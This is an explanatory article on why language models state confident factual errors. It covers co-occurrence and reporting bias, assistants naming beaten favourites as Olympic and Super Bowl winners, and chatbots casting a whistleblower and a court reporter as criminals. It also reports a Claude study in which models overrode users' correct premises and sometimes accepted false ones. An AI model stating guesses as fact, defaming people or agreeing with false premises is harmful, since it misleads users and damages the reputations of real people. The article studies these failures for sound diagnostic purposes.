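# Frequency-driven factual errors in language models: when what is most discussed is mistaken for what happened

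## How a model can know who was in the story and not what happened

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions by generating text. Their answers are often right but sometimes confidently wrong, and the errors are not always random. For instance, a model may name the favourite who lost a final as its winner. A frequency-driven error is a wrong answer that a model gives because that answer appears with the subject more often than the right one does, either in the model's training text or in documents supplied with the question. Some assistants' wrong answers about skating at the 2026 Winter Olympics look like errors of this kind, though the resemblance does not prove that frequency caused them.

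### Where the answers come from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the word the writer used becomes a little more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as true or false; the training text supplies only examples of fluent language. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, but a pet's birthday follows none. The winner of a particular final is more like the birthday, because no general rule about sport or match reports determines the name.

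A model's parametric memory is what it can answer from its trained weights alone. Most assistants supplement it with retrieval, which fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) described an early version in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and converted each one into a list of numbers. Their system converted the question in the same way, selected the handful of passages whose numbers matched it best, and gave them to a language model with the question so that it could write the answer. A good match indicates that a passage is relevant, so a preview of a final and a report of it can both match the question "who won?" well, although only the report contains the answer.

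*Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey, presents retrieval as the remedy for a model's inability to learn new information after training. But a model with retrieval still draws on what it memorized in training. On one standard set of questions, the system that Lewis's team built gave the right answer in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained it. A knowledge conflict occurs when this memory contradicts a document, or when two documents contradict each other.

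Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, use the triple Canada, capital, Ottawa. To test a model on it, they write "The capital of Canada is" and check which word the model puts next. For a sporting final, the subject is the event, the relation is "winner" and the object is a person. The subject and object are names, and only the relation describes what happened. Kang and Choi imagine a body of text in which Toronto appears with Canada far more often than Ottawa does. A model that relied on co-occurrence, the appearance of two names in the same document, would answer "Toronto".

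A model can learn that two names go together without learning how they are related. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) trained existing models further on facts about invented countries. Each country had a capital and each capital was famous for an animal, and the training text stated every fact plainly in ten different wordings. The models then gave the right capital a much higher probability than a random city. But they gave it almost the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". One of them, LLaMA 3 8B, answered every direct question correctly but only 38.8% of the questions that required it to combine two facts. That second figure rose to 92.5% when the training passages conveyed the facts indirectly and mentioned other cities just as often as the right one. The experiment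 used only twenty pairs of made-up facts, far fewer than a model meets in its full training, but it shows that a model can pass a simple quiz using co-occurrence alone.

### Mentioning an event and reporting it

Much of what people write about a final does not report its result. "She will win", "she could still win", "she did not win" and "her coach insists that she won" all put the same name beside the same event and the same verb. Linguists use the term veridicality for whether readers take an event mentioned in a text to have happened. De Marneffe, Manning and Potts (2012) found in *Did It Happen?* that this judgment depends on context and knowledge of the world as well as the meanings of individual words. The dataset *MAVEN-Fact* (2024) labels mentioned events as certain, certain not to have happened, possible, possibly not, or unknown, but a count of co-occurrences treats all five alike.

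Models have had trouble with these distinctions even when the sentence was in front of them. In *Zero-Shot Belief*, Murzaku and Rambow (2025) give the example of a reporter who writes that a company said it is phasing out old routers, which vouches for the company's statement but not for the phasing out. Murzaku and Rambow asked seven models to identify who commits to what in sentences like this. For claims attributed to someone other than the author, the best model scored 25.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and spurious labels. Most of its mistakes concerned who the source was or which words counted as events, but in 53 cases it chose the wrong label, notably by marking an event as true or probable when it lay in the future or nobody had committed to it. Newer models have since replaced all seven, but these models were explicitly told to make the distinction, and next-word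 training includes no such instruction.

Plain factual prose has the same property. In *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010) took pairs of names that a database listed as related, such as a person and their country of nationality, and read sentences that contained both. The relation was not expressed in 31% of those sentences in the New York Times and 13% in Wikipedia. They explain that citizens mostly live in their own country and take part in events there, so news stories name both, but few readers need to be told the person's citizenship. How often two names appear together therefore depends on the kind of text as well as on the facts.

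### What people bother to write down

Writers also do not choose their subjects in proportion to how often things happen. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call the resulting mismatch between the world and its description "reporting bias". In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Plane crashes came up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006. They attribute the mismatch to people leaving out what their readers can take for granted and writing about what interests them.

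Races are among their examples. Most races have at least as many losers as winners, yet "won the race" appeared 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times. Because winning is notable, reporting bias will often put the right name on top, and a model that chose the most-mentioned name would get many finals right. It would make mistakes when the most notable person didn't win, as when previews focus on a famous favourite and later articles cover that favourite's shock defeat.

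Gordon and Van Durme studied programs that collected general knowledge from text by counting, and modern language models do more than count. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some reporting bias. But Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found that for models that combine images and text, more data and larger size did not by themselves produce skills, such as counting and spatial reasoning, that depend on details people leave out of captions. Neither result applies directly to a fact such as who won a final, because a model may work out a typical colour from many related descriptions but has to learn a single result from text about that result.

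### A toy example

The numbers below are invented, and the formula is an illustration that doesn't model how transformers (the neural networks behind current language models) compute.

Suppose that 1,000 documents discuss a final. The favourite, who lost, appears in 700 of them and the winner in 500, so some documents name both. Statements of the result favour the winner by 0.6 to 0.4. The favourite's 0.4 might come from predictions worded as certainties, garbled reports and sentences about earlier titles. Each candidate then gets a score:

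score = λ · log(result evidence) + (1 − λ) · log(co-occurrence share)

The co-occurrence shares are 0.7 and 0.5. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much statements of the result count relative to mere mentions. The candidate with the higher score (the one closer to zero) becomes the answer.

| λ | Favourite's score | Winner's score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.525 | −0.638 | Favourite (wrong) |
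| 0.45 | −0.609 | −0.611 | Favourite (wrong), just |
| 0.60 | −0.692 | −0.584 | Winner (right) |

The favourite scores higher than the right answer when (1 − λ) · log(0.7/0.5) exceeds λ · log(0.6/0.4). With natural logarithms, that is 0.336 · (1 − λ) > 0.405 · λ, which holds when λ is below about 0.45. The evidence for the right answer is still present at these values of λ, but it is outweighed. This is overridden knowledge, as opposed to missing knowledge, where the model never learned the fact.

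The threshold depends on both the document counts and the clarity of the reporting, so a lopsided count alone is not enough to predict an error. If the favourite appears in only 500 documents, the same as the winner, the mentions cancel out and the winner prevails at any λ above zero. If the favourite appears in 900, the threshold rises to 0.59. With the original counts of 700 and 500, clearer reporting of the result, say 0.9 to 0.1, lowers the threshold to 0.13.

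### When frequency is to blame

Four things must hold before the label "frequency-driven" fits an error:

1. The wrong answer has an association with the subject and is not an arbitrary guess.
2. The counts favour it over the right answer, in the training text or in the retrieved documents.
3. The right answer was available to learn, or to read.
4. The error changes when the counts change.

Whether a fact was in the training text matters because guessing from association can be sensible when it wasn't. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) observe in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* that if Enrico Fermi's birthplace was missing from that text, a model does well to guess Rome from his Italian name. They therefore tested models on facts from Wikipedia, which was part of the training text.

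In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) check more directly whether a model has stored a fact. They show it the Wikipedia passage containing the fact, cut off just before the answer, and either let it continue the text or ask it the question there. Given this context, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro produced 95–98% of the 2,150 facts in the test. But when asked ordinary questions without step-by-step reasoning, the same models failed on roughly a quarter to a third of the facts. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 5 percentage points fewer facts from the least viewed pages than from the most viewed, but it recalled 21 points fewer. So a model that gets a fact wrong has often stored it, at least when the fact comes from Wikipedia. But a failure to recall the right answer does not by itself show that a more frequent answer displaced it.

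It is harder to show that counts cause an error than that they correlate with it. Elazar and colleagues describe the classic test as retraining the model on text with altered counts, which is highly impractical for a large model. They instead estimated the effect statistically from existing data, and found that co-occurrence influenced the answers of the 32 models they examined. Their estimate depends on their assumptions about what else affects the answers. Those assumptions need care, because *LMEnt* (2025) reports that during training, models forgot some facts that appeared more than a thousand times and learned some that appeared ten times or fewer. When a fact appears in training and how the text writes a name may also matter. The experiment is much easier with retrieval, because a researcher can add or remove documents and ask again.

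### Other explanations for the same wrong answer

A model whose training ended before the final cannot have learned the result, so when it names the favourite it is in effect repeating a forecast. Outdated text can also lead a model to state something that is no longer true. Gordon and Van Durme mention the many sentences that call George Bush the president, which remained in circulation after he left office. Both frequency and age could explain an error in such a case, and the dates of the training text and of the documents help to separate their effects.

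Models are most likely to lack long-tail facts, those about subjects that few documents mention. A model that lacks a fact could decline to answer, but according to OpenAI, the usual tests reward guessing. On a set of short factual questions, its older o4-mini model declined 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. The two were right about equally often, at 24% and 22%, so the difference in errors came almost entirely from how often each model guessed.

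Sometimes the user supplies the wrong answer. The question "How did the favourite celebrate her gold?" assumes she won when she didn't, and a model that tends to agree with users may accept this regardless of how often its training data mentions each athlete. Asking again in neutral words can test whether the phrasing caused the error.

A model guesses from type when its answer suits the kind of question but has little to do with the particular subject. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies and found that the models first learned the general distribution of answers, such as which birthplaces were common, and only later which birthplace belonged to whom. A model stuck at the earlier stage guesses from type and gives similar answers about different people, whereas one that relies on the subject's associations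 might answer "Chicago" to several different questions about Barack Obama.

The last alternative explanation is that the model confuses two similar events. The favourite may have won the previous year's final, or a different event at the same championships, and the model attaches that win to the wrong event. Checking whether the wrong answer is correct for a similar event will expose many such cases. A match does not always rule out frequency as a cause, because a famous athlete tends to compete in both events and to receive more coverage than anyone else in either.

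## Assistants that named the wrong winner

On 13 February 2026, before that evening's free skate at the Winter Olympics in Milan, two AI assistants answered that the American figure skater Ilia Malinin had won the men's individual title. Malinin was the overwhelming favourite. According to CBS News' *Ilia Malinin misses Olympic medal after falling in free skate* (2026), he was unbeaten in his last 14 full competitions and led by about five points after the short program, the first of the event's two parts. He fell twice in the free skate, the second part, and finished eighth with 264.49 points. Mikhail Shaidorov of Kazakhstan won the gold with 291.58.

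### The Olympic tracking study

Both answers appear in Seer Interactive's *The Story AI Tells First Is the Story That Sticks* (2026). Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, sent identical prompts to seven assistants: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity, Meta AI, and Google Search's AI Mode and AI Overviews. Between 6 and 14 February it collected 8,943 responses, of which 3,850 (to 365 prompts) concerned Malinin. The rest concerned Lindsey Vonn, a skier whose comeback from retirement ended when she crashed 13 seconds into the Olympic downhill. The agency called an answer a hallucination only if it made a specific claim that was false at the time, so "Malinin is a strong contender" never counted.

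Up to 12 February, the five assistants with web access accurately described Malinin as the favourite and then as the leader. After that their answers diverged:

| Assistant | 13 February, morning | 13 February, later | 14 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Result pending | In transition | Eighth |
| AI Mode | Result pending | In transition | Eighth |
| AI Overviews | Team event only | In transition | Eighth |
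| Perplexity | Malinin won | Result pending | No data |
| Gemini | Malinin won | Malinin won | Event not yet held |
| Claude | No current information | No current information | No current information |
| Meta AI | Invented score | No current information | No current information |

Each cell is the agency's verdict on an assistant for a whole period. The agency doesn't report how many times it asked who won the gold or how many of the answers were wrong, so the study gives no error rate.

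The morning answers clearly came before the event, because ChatGPT and AI Mode correctly said that day, in answer to the same question, that the result was still open. It is less clear whether Gemini's later answer also came before the result. NBC Olympics scheduled the last two groups of skaters for 3 to 5 pm on its American timetable, so an answer from the early afternoon would still have preceded the result. According to Seer Interactive's *What AI Thinks About Your Brand Is Already Written* (2026), the project's final report, the agency ran its prompts three times a day on important medal days but did not time-stamp individual responses.

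The findings also call for caution because the agency sells advice on how brands appear in AI answers, and the final report's main message, that AI "completes the most familiar story", leads into an offer of help. Seer Interactive's *An Olympic-Sized View into How LLMs Actually Think* (2026) did set out the hypotheses before the Games began, including the prediction that old stories would persist. But AI tools did the first round of scoring, people did not check every response, and the agency couldn't see which model versions it was testing. The original count of wrong assistants was two. Seer Interactive's later summary, *The GEO Olympics Study* (2026), puts it at four of the five with web access and doesn't explain the difference.

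The observation window was also short. The agency had predicted that old stories would persist in at least 60% of responses for at least seven days. It declared the prediction supported, although its data ended one day after Malinin's defeat and six days after Vonn's crash. It puts persistence in "conversational" assistants at effectively 100%, but that figure rests on Claude and Meta AI, which had no web access in the study. They failed to update because they lacked the new information, not because the old story was popular.

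An earlier test showed the same division. Seer Interactive's *How Fast Does AI Learn?* (2026) scored answers from 0 to 3 for awareness of Vonn's training crash on 30 January. After the crash, the five assistants with web access averaged between 2.26 and 2.80, while Claude averaged 0.08 and Meta AI 0.04. Some of Meta AI's answers still listed her as retired since 2019.

### A real gold medal from the wrong event

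Malinin did win a gold medal in Milan, but it was in the team event, five days before the individual final. Golden Skate (2026) reports that he placed first in the team event's men's free skate with 200.03 points, securing the American victory over Japan by 69 points to 68. Perplexity wrongly said that he won the individual title "in the men's free skate on February 8", which was the date of his team event win. Both Perplexity and Gemini cited pages about the team event as evidence.

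So the assistants may simply have confused two similar events. Seer Interactive's preferred explanation is that nearly everyone had predicted a Malinin win and the assistants assembled the expected result from related facts. Both explanations could be true, since many confident previews could make the assistants more likely to misread the team result. But the confusion alone explains the date and the citations, and the agency never counted the previews or checked whether the answers changed when some were missing.

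A better test would be an overwhelming favourite who had won no similar medal. The closest case is Chloe Kim, the American snowboarder. According to Seer Interactive, ChatGPT named her as the winner of a third consecutive Olympic title six days before the halfpipe final, citing Olympics.com. She finished second to Choi Gaon of South Korea (CBS News, *American snowboarder Chloe Kim takes silver in women's halfpipe*, 2026). Halfpipe has no team event, but Kim had won at the two previous Games, so pages about those wins could have caused the same kind of error.

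The agency also compares Malinin with Vonn. Gemini's answers reflected her crash the same day but took more than 24 hours to reflect his defeat, which the agency attributes to a stronger consensus about Malinin. Two athletes are too few to support this, and their cases differ in other ways. Malinin lost late in the evening, which by itself pushes many corrections into the next day, and Vonn had no recent Olympic win that an assistant could mistake for the result being asked about. The later summary also gives another explanation for the delay, which is that Gemini tends to skip its web search and answer from training when a question is worded as if the event lies ahead, even if it is over. An outdated search snippet could also have caused the delay.

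Before the free skate, the correct answer was that nobody had won yet, so Malinin's name was not replacing that of an actual winner. The wrong answers were strongly associated with the subject, which is one requirement for a frequency-driven error, but the study does not show whether frequency caused them.

### Results announced before the game

Assistants had made this kind of mistake before. On 8 February 2023, the Associated Press asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot for the most important sports news of the past 24 hours. O'Brien (2023) reports in *The AP asked Bing about sports news on LeBron's big day* that Bing said the Philadelphia Eagles had beaten the Kansas City Chiefs 31–28 in the Super Bowl and named three songs from the half-time show. The game was still four days away, and the Chiefs went on to win it 38–35 (Fortune, 2024).

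The same thing happened a year later with the next Super Bowl, in which the Chiefs beat the San Francisco 49ers 25–22 in overtime. NESN (2024) quotes an answer to a user who had asked about the betting odds. The answer gave the date as 11 February 2024, the day of the game, and reported that the 49ers had won 34–28 the day before. NESN attributes it to ChatGPT, but htxt, a technology news site, describes a screenshot with the same score and attributes it to Google's Gemini. Before the game, Microsoft's Copilot also named the 49ers as winners and said their quarterback had rallied them to an upset.

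Frequency explains these answers poorly. Almost any preview of a final names both teams, so a count of mentions would hardly favour either. And a model repeating the most common prediction would not report an upset.

Apple's mistake about the darts player Luke Littler came from summarising a correct news story wrongly. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features on the iPhone, condenses several news alerts into one. According to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*, the software turned a story about Littler winning his semi-final into "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship". The summary appeared on Friday 3 January 2025, hours before the final. Littler won the final 7–3, as the BBC reported that night, so anyone who checked the summary a day later would have found nothing wrong with it.

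Another summary from the same day, that "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal" had come out as gay, looks more like a frequency-driven error. Nadal is Spanish, and the story appears to have been about João Lucas Reis da Silva, a much less famous Brazilian player. The software either replaced Reis da Silva's name with a more common one or, if the original alert contained only "Brazilian tennis player", guessed the name.

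Hours before the Eagles played the Washington Commanders in December 2025, a post in Google's app reported that the Eagles had won 27–17 and clinched their division. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google app hiccup jumps the gun before the Eagles-Commanders game* (2025) found that the post linked to an accurate preview, which noted that the Eagles could win a second straight division title. It took only one article for a possible event to be reported as fact.

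The timing of the answers that named a winner, set beside the actual results, is as follows:

| Answer | When the assistant gave it | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Bing: Eagles won the Super Bowl | Four days before | Chiefs won |
| ChatGPT or Gemini: 49ers won the Super Bowl | Day of the game, before the result | Chiefs won |
| Copilot: 49ers won the Super Bowl | Before the game | Chiefs won |
| Apple: Littler won the championship | Hours before the final | Littler won |
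| ChatGPT: Kim won the halfpipe | Six days before | Kim came second |
| Perplexity: Malinin won the gold | Hours before the free skate | Malinin came eighth |
| Gemini: Malinin won the gold | Hours before, and again later that day | Malinin came eighth |

Only Gemini's repeated answer might have come after the result. In the other cases, assistants presented a forecast, a guess or an earlier win as a finished event. None of these cases shows a model choosing a favourite over a winner whose victory it could have read about.

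### Old results that models could have learned

Studying that situation requires questions about events from well before the models' training ended. Biester (2025), in *Sports and Women's Sports*, asked six language models about Olympic team events held between 1988 and 2021. She chose 169 men's events and the 169 matching women's events. She asked each question both with the gender stated, as in a question about the medallists in the women's coxed eights in rowing at the 2012 Games, and with the gender left out.

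When the question stated the gender, the models answered about equally accurately for men's and women's events. Biester scored each answer from 0 to 1 with a measure that penalises both missing and wrong countries. The gaps between men's and women's events ranged from 0.05 in favour of women to 0.01 in favour of men, and none was statistically significant.

Many answers named a gender even when the question didn't. Biester scored each of these answers +1 if it listed only the men's medallists, −1 if it listed only the women's and 0 if it listed both. GPT-4o named a gender in 86% of its answers and averaged 0.13 on them, so men-only answers outnumbered women-only answers by 13 percentage points. The six models' averages ranged from 0.04 to 0.22, and four were significant.

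Other answers listed medallists without mentioning gender, and Biester compared these with both the men's and the women's results. Suppose a model names Germany, Canada and Serbia for the 2012 rowing eights. Two of the three match the men's medallists (Germany, Canada and Great Britain) and one matches the women's (the United States, Canada and the Netherlands), so the answer scores 2/3 − 1/3, or about 0.33 towards men. The largest model from each of the three developers averaged between 0.27 and 0.29, and the smaller models between 0.03 and 0.16. Part of that difference may arise because less accurate models more often name countries that match neither list.

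The question allowed either reading, so these answers are not exactly false. But a reader who wanted the women's result would get the wrong medallists, often without warning, from a model that could have given the right ones. Biester suggests that the models reflect the greater attention given to men's sport. The pattern across sports supports her suggestion. Fencing averaged 0.43 and swimming 0.36 towards men, while artistic gymnastics, where American television has long given women a large share of its coverage, averaged 0.32 towards women. She did not count mentions in the training text, however, and everyday usage could produce much the same pattern. She notes, for example, that the men's basketball league in the United States is called the "National Basketball Association", while the women's league has "Women's" in its name.

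### The missing test of beaten finalists

No published study appears to have systematically tested whether models name losing finalists as winners. To test this, researchers could ask models in neutral words who won past finals that the favourite lost, then compare the errors with those for finals that the favourite won.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) covers a similar subject, but it measures forecasts rather than claims about what happened. It had seven model versions predict the 2026 football World Cup, each with and without access to further information and with two styles of prompt, for 28 sets of predictions. Eighteen had France as champion, and only five had Spain, the actual winner. All 28 had Portugal winning a group that Colombia won. Models can therefore agree on the wrong favourite.

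*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) asked about past winners in baseball, American football and tennis. The paper dropped the sports questions from its main analysis because Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, answered 23 of the 26 wrongly and declined the other three. When asked who won the men's French Open in 2023, it replied that Alexander Zverev had beaten Novak Djokovic in the final. Djokovic won the tournament and is the more famous of the two, so a model that went by fame alone would have answered correctly.

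## Right names in the wrong roles: a whistleblower, a court reporter and a sitcom scene

Besides naming the wrong person, as when it calls a beaten favourite the champion, a model can give the right person the wrong role. In 2023 ChatGPT described Brian Hood, who had exposed an Australian bribery scandal, as having gone to prison for it. Hood's name would appear beside the scandal whether he had paid the bribes or reported them, so co-occurrence alone could not distinguish the two roles.

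### The whistleblower

In 2005 Hood, then chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials. He reported the bribery, and criminal charges, guilty pleas and large fines followed over nearly a decade, he told The Courier, a newspaper in Victoria. He became mayor of Hepburn Shire, northwest of Melbourne, in November 2022. According to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023), members of the public told him about ChatGPT's version.

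Independent Australia quotes a list of the false claims from Hood's lawyers. In ChatGPT's version, Hood faced accusations of paying bribes to Malaysian, Indonesian and Vietnamese officials from 1999 to 2005, and had approved payments to an arms dealer in Malaysia. ChatGPT also wrote that he had admitted two counts of false accounting and received a prison sentence of two and a half years. These claims were mixed with accurate statements. Hood recalled answers of five or six paragraphs, some of which had every name, date and place right.

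Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice, the letter that opens a defamation claim in Australia. He says the company ignored it at first and later relied on a website disclaimer that ChatGPT wasn't fully accurate. OpenAI then changed ChatGPT so that the newer version described his role correctly and the older one returned an error message when users asked about his past. These changes reduced the damages he could expect, and he dropped the case because of its cost. Hood would also have had to prove that enough people had seen the false account, according to Wilding (2024).

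Accounts differ on how the dispute ended. Panichi (2024), in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, writes that OpenAI quietly settled a lawsuit, agreeing to remove the false content. O'Brien Solicitors, an Australian law firm, says the dispute never reached litigation. On either account, it ended before a court could examine why ChatGPT had made the mistake.

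Frequency could explain the error, because news stories about a bribery scandal mostly concern the people accused, so words such as "guilty" and "sentenced" may surround every name in them, including the whistleblower's. But nobody has published a count of what the training text contained about Hood. ChatGPT may instead have given him a real defendant's conviction, since the scandal did lead to guilty pleas and ChatGPT specified a charge, a number of counts and a length of sentence. It could make that mistake even if most articles described Hood correctly.

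The wording of the question may have contributed too. Wilding and Sands (2023), in *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?*, both describe users asking about Hood's role in the scandal, a phrase people tend to use about culprits. Asking who had exposed the scandal would have better tested whether ChatGPT had the right answer stored. No one appears to have tried this before OpenAI blocked questions about Hood's past on the older version.

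### The court reporter

Martin Bernklau covered trials at the Tübingen district court in Germany for decades. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Microsoft's Copilot to see what it would say about his articles. The chatbot described a 54-year-old man of that name who had confessed in a child abuse case, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. In a German television report, published as an English transcript by the video platform alugha, Bernklau recounts another answer, about a 37-year-old drug addict, escapee and hostage-taker. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that a third answer described him as a mortician who had exploited grieving women. Copilot also gave his address, telephone number and directions.

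The crimes came from trials Bernklau had covered. The differing ages suggest that Copilot attached his name to several defendants separately rather than merging their crimes into one invented biography.

Bernklau's criminal complaint failed because no person counted as the author of the answers. The accusations disappeared after the Bavarian data protection office contacted Microsoft, but returned three days later. Microsoft pointed to its terms of use, and Bernklau hired a lawyer. By September 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), Microsoft had set up an automatic reply stating that he was not guilty of any of it. *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) describes a retired journalist with the same story, evidently Bernklau, whose attempt at legal action had at first failed.

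At least one German court has since taken a stricter line. In June 2026 a Munich court ruled that Google can be directly liable for its AI-written search summaries (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). A summary had linked two publishers to scams and cited a law firm's warning that concerned a different company. The ruling is preliminary, and Google says it will appeal (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026).

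The Nieman Lab article, by the computing lecturer Simon Thorne, gives a frequency explanation for Bernklau's case. Thorne argues that the training text presumably included Bernklau's reports, so the words most strongly associated with his name were those of the crimes. Thorne did not measure this. He applies the same reasoning to Mark Walters, an American radio host whom ChatGPT falsely described as accused of embezzlement in a lawsuit by a gun-rights foundation. Walters had never worked for the foundation, and Thorne deduces that the training text linked them because they have similar aims. He has inferred the association from the error, so it can't also be evidence of what caused the error. (Thorne also writes that Walters successfully sued OpenAI. In fact a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over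 ChatGPT Output* (2025) records.)

Copilot could also search the web. Bernd Korz, alugha's chief executive, said on the television programme that it combines results from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, with ChatGPT. The error may have arisen when Copilot processed Bernklau's articles, rather than from anything the model had memorized. A court report often has the journalist's name directly above an opening such as "A 54-year-old man". A model that received even one such article without its layout could mistake the journalist's name for the man's.

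An incident in Sydney suggests that such an error needs little repetition. UTS reports that in 2025 a newspaper credited a graphic designer for illustrating a story about a three-year-old who went missing in 1970, and Google's AI summaries named the designer as the alleged murderer. The designer's connection to the case was that credit. Bernklau had years of bylines, so both explanations remain open in his case. Asking Copilot's underlying model the same question without web search could have helped distinguish between them.

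### A sitcom scene, asked about in three ways

Nobody can rerun those conversations as they happened, but a researcher can study a harmless error with a similar structure by asking the same question hundreds of times. In July 2026 the blogger shubhamg did this with an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, making about 2,250 calls to Anthropic's Claude models for the study *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*.

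In "The Beard" (1995), Jerry denies watching the soap opera *Melrose Place*, and the police officer he is dating arranges a polygraph test. His friend George, the show's habitual liar, refuses to coach him and offers only the line "It's not a lie if you believe it." When shubhamg described Jerry's part correctly, Claude Opus 4.8 replied that the character was George, not Jerry. It said George was dating a police officer called Gwen, the name of one of Jerry's girlfriends in a later episode, and that Jerry coached George with the line George says to Jerry in the episode.

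Before collecting data, shubhamg published a plan that fixed the test questions, the predictions and the grading rules. The plan set out three framings for each fact:

- With no premise, the user simply asks which character takes the polygraph. A wrong answer suggests that the model doesn't know.
- With a true premise, the user says or implies that it was Jerry. A model that answers the plain question correctly but rejects this premise has the fact and overrides it.
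- With a false premise, the user says it was George. A model that goes along with this may just be agreeing with the user.

The study used the API, the interface through which programs call a model. This made it possible to switch off web search and to add or leave out the hidden instructions that Anthropic's claude.ai app gives the model. The main true-premise question was shubhamg's original phone message, typing errors included. The table gives the number of wrong answers:

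| Model | No premise | True premise, messy | True premise, messy, app instructions | True premise, tidied, app instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 1 of 180 | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Opus 5 | 7 of 90 | 2 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Fable 5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5 of 36 | 5 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 4 of 36 |
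| Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 36 (declined all) | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Opus 4.8 answered the plain question almost perfectly, but in 19 of 30 calls it wrongly corrected a user who was right. This is overridden knowledge, and the wrong name can't have come from the user's wording, because the user had said Jerry. Opus 5, which came out the night before the post, made the same mistake in only 2 of 30 calls, though it did worse than Opus 4.8 on the plain question. Six of its seven errors on that question came at the lowest reasoning setting.

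The first two columns differ in more than tidiness, because the phone message contains a premise as well as typing errors. Removing the typing errors cut Opus 4.8's wrong corrections from 14 to 5 of 30 when the app's instructions were present. In a separate run of eight calls each, a tidy true-premise question produced one wrong correction, and a messy version with a small deliberate mistake produced five. The same changes had no effect on five better-known facts. Messy wording seems to have made an existing weakness in this one memory worse.

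Sonnet 4.6 lacked the fact. When asked directly, it named George 20 times, Elaine 16 times and Jerry never. It did well on the phone message only because it agreed with a user who happened to be right. Haiku 4.5 also seemed to lack the fact, but it declined to guess.

More reasoning did not help Opus 4.8, which was wrong in 10 of 15 messy calls at low effort and 9 of 15 at high effort. When shubhamg offered it a search tool, Opus 4.8 still answered from memory in 45 of 48 calls and got 18 of those wrong. Opus 5 answered from memory in 33 calls and made no such error.

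When given a false premise, some models made the opposite error and accepted it. shubhamg tested eight facts in all three framings on three models, with five calls for each combination. Opus 4.8 wrongly corrected true statements in 6 of 40 calls and accepted false ones in 5 of 40. The older Opus 4.7 wrongly corrected 1 and accepted 6, and Fable 5 made neither error. All 18 errors involved three sitcom facts.

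### How name matching misgraded the answers

At first shubhamg graded responses with a program that took the first relevant name as the model's answer. As a result, the program recorded errors that the models hadn't made. When responses began "The Lexow Committee investigated", it recorded that the model had named the investigator as the criminal, because the committee is named after him. It marked five correct answers about *Django Unchained* wrong because the film's title contains a character's name. On some history questions, models repeated a false name to correct it, and the program reported that they had accepted the name nearly every time, when they never had.

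The rule also hid errors. Sonnet 5 gave Jerry's part to Elaine or Kramer, but the program searched only for Jerry and George, so it counted a response such as "it's actually Elaine, not Jerry" as Jerry. The program scored 12 of 13 wrong corrections by Sonnet 5 as correct.

shubhamg replaced the program with readers who judged what each response asserted. Rereading the phone-message responses lowered the headline rate for Opus 4.8 from 70% to 63%. Most of the readers, however, were themselves Claude models, chiefly Fable 5, with spot checks by the blogger. A second reading of 90 verdicts agreed with every one, but nobody did a blind human grading. An automatic test of beaten finalists would run into the same trouble, since "The favourite lost to an outsider" is a correct answer that starts with the wrong competitor.

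### No role swaps among real people

Hood's case was one of shubhamg's reasons for doing the study. Five of its questions, all about dead people and settled records, were designed to tempt models into mixing up people's roles, such as accuser and accused. The eight-fact run included three more questions about real people. No model swapped anyone's role under any framing. In the five-question test, the models rejected both the plausible false versions and the absurd ones in 25 of 25 calls each, so they were not simply accepting whatever sounded likely.

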